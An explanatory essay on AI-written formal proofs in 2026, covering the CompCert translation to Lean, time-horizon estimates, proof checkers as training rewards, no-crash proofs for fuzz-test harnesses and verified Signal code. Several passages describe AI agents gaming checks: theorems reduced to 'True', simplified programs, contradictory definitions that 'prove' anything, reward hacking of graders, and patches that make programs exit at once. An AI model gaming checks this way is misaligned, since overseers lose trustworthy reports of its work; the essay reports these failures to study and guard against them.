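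Another commenter hoped that the same approach could bring seL4, CompCert and similar projects into a single proof system. Later in 2026, a different group translated the core of CompCert, the verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how one expert directed many AI agents and finished in about six weeks. The source had 149,000 lines, and the agents rebuilt the proofs as well as the statements. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents gave technical direction.

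This largely answers the doubt that AI can handle more than a tutorial. But unlike Theorem with the textbook, Wang and colleagues did not prove that their Lean version is equivalent to the Rocq original. They had AI reviewers compare the two. The first review found 1,091 theorem statements that had become just "True", although the code had passed its earlier checks. Typewise isomorphism rules out this error. Review and repair used about 59% of the project's recorded computing, measured by the amount of text the models read and wrote.

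The group also ran the old and new compilers on more than 18,000 programs and found that both produced identical intermediate code at every stage tested. Such tests can show that the new compiler behaves like the old one, but not that its theorems still mean the same thing. Users must rely on the AI reviewers for that. In one late round of review, 25 of the project's 166 units lacked an accepted result, and the expert waived the remaining planned checks. A specification generator would have been valuable here.

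Rocq-dove's definition of isomorphism might also have needed changes. CompCert uses a kind of infinite sequence that Lean does not directly support, so the agents represented each sequence as a function from positions to events. Two such functions are equal if they agree at every position, but proving Rocq's own infinite sequences equal on that basis requires an extra assumption. The agents' sensible translation would probably fail under rocq-dove's definition until someone revised the definition or accepted the assumption. If new codebases keep raising such cases, human effort is not quite constant, though it should still grow far more slowly than the amount of code.

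### The comparison with METR's time horizons

Theorem also used *lf-lean* to estimate how quickly AI is improving at verified programming. It used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that it is predicted to complete half the time. Theorem timed people on the hardest problems that AI had solved in *lf-lean* and in three earlier verification benchmarks, counting only the time to write the program, not the proof. It fitted a curve to the four results and concluded that verified programming "appears to be catching up" with ordinary programming.

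Four points are very few for a trend. They also measure something different from METR's points, because a model that solved one hard problem may fail most others of the same length. In an appendix, Theorem gives *lf-lean* a time horizon of three person-months, the estimated time to write the whole translation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* excludes this kind of sum and treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Theorem itself calls the proof tasks in *lf-lean* "essentially independent".

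The comparison was also soon out of date. The best model on Theorem's chart, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Two weeks after the post, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking that number literally, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November the time horizon of the latest models was about a work week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

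Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so equal multiples on METR's scale also don't represent equal gains, and fast progress on short verification problems is weak evidence about long ones. Theorem's chart is best read as a rough estimate from early 2026. The compiler translation is better evidence that AI has improved at verification since then.

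### Sloppy formal code

In January 2026, some specialists in formal verification warned of faults in AI-written formal code besides checker bugs and hidden assumptions. An AI may define a concept in a way that makes the theorem trivial. It may replace a complicated program with a simpler one and prove the simpler one correct. Or it may write definitions that are correct but so awkward that further proofs about them are needlessly hard.

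The rocq-dove grader catches several of these faults. It rejects trivial theorems and simplified programs because they don't match the source, and it rejects proofs that rest on unsupported assumptions. It also rejects translations that inconsistently fill in details the source leaves open. For example, the source might assume that the real numbers exist and have certain properties, without constructing them. An agent could define the real numbers as an empty set and keep the assumption that there is at least one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could then "prove" every equivalence.

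It does not look for bugs in Rocq or in the import tool, which are both part of the trusted base. The trusted base also includes an assumption that Theorem added to account for a difference in how Rocq and Lean treat proofs. Theorem says this assumption is consistent with software verification projects.

The grader does not check for awkward code and may even encourage it. *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (Gross, 2026) gives the "(very big) caveat" that the strict test pushes models to copy the structure of the original instead of writing natural Lean. The translation was about four times as long as the source. Theorem suspects this was partly because models used longer names and clumsier constructions to get an exact match. The awkwardness will bother programmers who have to maintain the code, though it may not bother people who only run it.

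### Proof checking as a training reward

Theorem hopes to use rocq-dove to train models as well as to check them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming, the score usually comes from tests, which miss bugs, or from another model, which may reward code that merely looks good. A proof checker is much harder to fool. Because rocq-dove derives specifications from source code, it could turn any existing Rocq project into training tasks without anyone writing the specifications.

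Later results support the general idea, although they come from other systems. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a model trained with a program verifier as the main source of reward. Its success rate on DafnyBench, a test of verified programming, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The model also improved on three problem sets it had not trained on, including one in a proof language that was new to it.

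Other researchers have produced such tasks from ordinary code. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) starts with Rust solutions to programming puzzles and converts them automatically into Lean. Of 2,356 attempted conversions, 2,045 passed every stage, including a test that the Rust and Lean versions gave the same results. An AI agent then writes the specifications. This extends the supply of tasks far beyond existing Rocq projects, but it lacks rocq-dove's main safeguard of taking the specification from the source and not from an AI.

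Training also makes any gap in the grader more serious. If a model happens to find a way to pass without a real proof, it earns the full reward, and training makes it more likely to do it again. The system trained on DafnyBench therefore includes an integrity audit that can overrule the verifier. Anyone who trains a model with rocq-dove would need similar protection against flaws in the import tool and in Rocq itself, because a model may make millions of attempts and only one has to find a flaw.

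## Proofs about compiled programs, and what people must still trust, April to November 2026

In April 2026, a programmer used an AI agent to attack the Lean version of zlib, a compression library that other AI agents had written and proved correct. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the agent fuzz-tested the library, feeding it large numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashed. After about 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code and one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program.

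When a program asks for space for an array of *n* bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. It stores the total as a 64-bit number, which goes back to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. A request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes therefore gets only 23 bytes, and the program can then write far past the end of that space. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header can trigger this. A similar file crashed the library's archive reader, which no proof covered and which never compared the size in the header with the size of the file.

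The proof was valid throughout, but it was about functions written in Lean and assumed the runtime was correct. One way to reduce what people must trust is to prove properties of the compiled program, because the proof can then cover the runtime's machine code too.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Theorem and Anthropic took this approach in October 2026 with 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), whose authors include Gross and Agrawal, describes the work. The companies used existing tests rather than asking anyone to write specifications. The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzz-tests open-source software. Each test has a harness, a short program that passes random input to the library and calls some of its functions. The test fails if the program crashes.

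The matching theorem is that no input under 64 MB crashes the program. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

In the conversion that *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes, a compiler turns the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors. It also adds checks that stop the program as soon as it reads outside its memory or does something that the C language leaves undefined. Without these checks, a program can damage its own memory and carry on, so "never crashes" would be a much weaker property. Software then combines the machine code with Theorem's mathematical models of the processor and of Linux to produce the theorem to be proved, which is that the program ends normally for every input under 64 MB, however the modelled Linux responds and wherever it places things in memory. This software is a specification generator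 in Theorem's sense, since nobody writes the individual theorems by hand. Claude writes the proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

Proofs about machine code don't require trusting the compiler, and one model of the processor works for programs in any language. Using RISC-V makes the proofs easier. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) compares code for checking whether two pieces of text are the same. The code takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V library that Theorem and Anthropic used, and 316 in a version from the usual Linux library for recent x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers.

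### Stuck proofs

Suppose a program reads a number from a file's header and then copies that many bytes into a space of 100 bytes. To prove that the program never crashes, Claude must show that the number is at most 100. This is easy if the program checks the number before copying. If it doesn't, no proof exists, and the missing condition shows how to trigger the bug, such as with a file that has 101 in its header. Claude then patches the library, the software generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude tries again.

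The process exposed hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes can trigger. Fuzz tests rarely reach these. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

Claude proved theorems for 239 harnesses in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). A typical proof has 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Lim and colleagues list the cost of generating so much text among the things that must come down before the method can become routine.

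To verify cJSON, a parser for the common text data format JSON, Claude wrote about 630,000 lines of proof for 391 lines of C. That is roughly 1,600 lines of proof per line of program, compared with 23 for seL4. The proof is extremely long by the standards of human verification, but only the proof checker's kernel has to process it.

The patches do need human attention. An agent rewarded for proving that a program never crashes could patch the program to exit immediately on every input. This is the same problem as the sorting program that returns an empty list. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for an audit. These precautions are sensible, but they are not part of the theorem, so anyone who relies on a patched library also relies on the audit.

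### An interpreter written by Claude

The libraries were old code, mostly written by people. Theorem's pitch is about new code written by AI, and one smaller experiment in the study comes closer to that. Claude wrote an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for a subset of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves.

The researchers then planted seven bugs in the interpreter. Random testing missed five of them, and the proof caught all seven.

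The five misses are more informative than the proof's perfect score. If a planted bug makes the interpreter depart from its specification, no valid proof can exist, so the perfect score mostly confirms that the specification covers the behaviour the bugs changed. Seven bugs is also a small sample, and planted bugs may not resemble those a model makes by accident. Still, the result is direct evidence that proof can find faults in AI-written code that ordinary testing misses.

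Python has no official formal definition, so someone also has to check the formal specification against CPython, the standard implementation. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the rest, perhaps 850 programs, were known edge cases. This is strong evidence for everyday behaviour, but if random testing can miss five of seven faults in an interpreter, it can also miss similar faults in the specification.

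The interpreter's proof also requires more trust than the proofs about the libraries. Claude wrote the proof for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Verus passes most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, which is far larger and more complicated than Rocq's kernel.

### What "never crashes" leaves out

The theorems about libraries apply only to single-threaded programs that have a fixed amount of memory and are static, with all their code in one file. Most software in daily use does not meet these conditions. Leip quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load the standard C library separately.

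A person who installs cJSON on a laptop therefore has a different program from the one in the theorem. Another compiler produced it, so the person must trust that compiler. The proof does not carry over to this program, but the bug fixes do, because they change the source code that everyone compiles.

A library can also work incorrectly without ever crashing. In Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), members of the same security team write that logic bugs, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a parser could pass a no-crash proof even if it silently dropped the last item of every list.

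A compression harness may compress its input, decompress the result and stop with an error if it differs from the original. Proving that such a harness never fails also proves that decompression restores the original data. Claude went further with the Linux kernel's zlib code, proving that it follows the published standard for the format. Both of these stronger guarantees were possible because someone had already written down what the code should do.

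Lim and colleagues, a group at the National University of Singapore that has worked on fuzz testing for more than a decade, object that a harness is a poor specification even for crashes. Programmers write harnesses to push random bytes through a library quickly, so a harness usually makes one fixed series of calls. The group gives the example of an invented library that reads data in chunks but has a bug: it compares each request with the total length of the data, not with what is left. If a program asks for 40 bytes twice and the data is 64 bytes long, only 24 bytes are left for the second request, and the library copies 16 bytes from beyond the end. The harness reads only once, so the theorem about it is true and Claude could prove it, but any ordinary program that reads twice would still hit the bug.

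The group examined 29 of the libraries with public proofs to see how much of a library a harness leaves out. On average, the harness used 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs. The cJSON harness used 6.5%. The group counts about 4,000 lines in all of cJSON, so the 391 lines in the cJSON example are presumably the part that its harness uses.

Their remedy is a harness that treats its input as instructions. Each pair of bytes selects a function to call and a value to pass to it, and the harness skips calls that break the library's rules, such as reading a file before opening it. A proof about this harness would hold for every program that follows the rules. AI agents wrote 29 such harnesses, and the researchers checked them by hand. On average, the harnesses use 89.3% of the functions. The researchers also found more bugs when they used the new harnesses for ordinary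 fuzz testing.

No one has yet proved a theorem about any of these harnesses, and doing so will be considerably harder than Claude's existing proofs, which can follow one known series of calls. A proof about a harness needs a fact that stays true after any number of calls in any permitted order, like the facts that hold at every step of insertion sort. In the library that reads in chunks, for example, the current position never passes the end of the data. A real library may need dozens of these facts about its internal state, and Claude would have to state and prove them in terms of machine instructions. The Singapore group has published the harnesses as a challenge.

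### Signal and its 26,000 trusted lines

Google DeepMind proved stronger properties of a narrower target. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified parts of libsignal, the library behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. Among other things, their AI agents proved forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. They also proved that a conversation becomes secure again after an intruder loses access. A library could violate either property without crashing.

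The proofs are in Lean and concern machine code for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones. The Signal code was unmodified, so there were no patches to audit. But the verified program handles only one-to-one sessions and messages, not everything in libsignal, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out.

No existing test described these properties. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and separate agents then had to prove exactly the statements that had been approved. They produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. What people have to trust is about 26,000 lines, made up of the specifications and the model of the processor. For every line that someone needs to review, then, there are 250 that nobody needs to read. (The announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol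 with Gemini*, mentions only "over three million lines" of proof, which would make the ratio about 115 to 1.)

The ratio overstates how much review the method saves. The 6.5 million lines exist only because the agents wrote a proof in Lean, and without it a reviewer would have read Signal's code instead. A longer proof of the same theorem would improve the ratio without saving any more review. It would be fairer to compare the 26,000 trusted lines with the program they describe, and for a small program the trusted lines could easily outnumber the program's own.

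Reading the 26,000 lines at 200 lines an hour would take 130 hours, more than three working weeks, and the reader would need to know Lean, cryptography and the processor's instruction set. Few people know all three. But the model of the processor is not specific to Signal. Once specialists have checked it, the next project on the same type of processor can reuse it, and only the specifications will be new.

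Zellic, a security company, has published a first proof for x86 with a partner, V12. The proof covers a complete run of one small program and assumes, among other things, that the program runs on the test machine's exact processor without outside interference.

### Whether the hard part is now the specification

Some specialists think this effort has moved the difficulty rather than removed it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argued in September that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove and about what. Their evidence is good, though they work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services of the kind described in its *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* and so has an interest in the conclusion that experts are still necessary.

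Part of what people must still trust is that a formal model matches the program it describes. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database etcd keeps its copies consistent, it returned more or less the textbook version of the algorithm, from the appendix of the original paper. The model passed every automatic check but had little in common with etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, such models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the real program.

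In another example, the error was in the formal statement to be proved. Researchers gave an AI tool a deliberately false piece of algebra: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The tool's formal version required *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption could never hold, which made the false statement provable. In another test, Lean accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original.

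The October study avoids the first of these problems because its theorems are about the machine code itself, so no AI had to describe the program. Tolmach and Klaus themselves recommend this sort of mechanical link. The study also largely avoids the second problem, because the maintainers wrote the harnesses for their own purposes before anyone planned a proof, and Claude could not choose an easier statement. The drawback is the narrowness that the Singapore group found. Existing tests are trustworthy as specifications partly because they require little of a program.

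Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but thinks machine-code proofs solve only a small part of the problem. The proofs still depend on models of a processor and of Linux, both of which need checking. Keles also observes that people used to trust projects such as CompCert and seL4 because specialists had reviewed them for years and built on them, and that even those had bugs. AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, and no community can give all of it that kind of scrutiny. Keles would have people state which properties of which program they have proved instead of using the phrase "formally verified". For cJSON, that would mean claiming only that no input under 64 MB crashes one particular test of it.

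The models are easier to fix than the specifications, because many projects can share them. A standing group maintains an official formal model of RISC-V. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, lists a translation of that model into Lean among the things a reader must trust in one of its verification projects. Each project that uses the same model is another chance to find its errors. Specifications can't be shared in this way, because each library has its own job.

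Publication helps with both. Anthropic is releasing proofs for the programs that needed no changes, along with the trusted components and the specifications that Claude could not prove. Anyone with enough computing time can rerun the kernel on a published proof, but this does not show whether the theorem was worth proving. The Singapore group read the published material and found how little of each library the harnesses used. By then, 32 of the 123 libraries had public proofs.

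The group left three of those 32 out of its own work. One was an application rather than a library. The other two, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, encrypt internet connections and are among the programs where a proof would be most valuable. Each offers more than 2,000 functions, and the researchers judged that a harness for so many would be too large for anyone to review properly.
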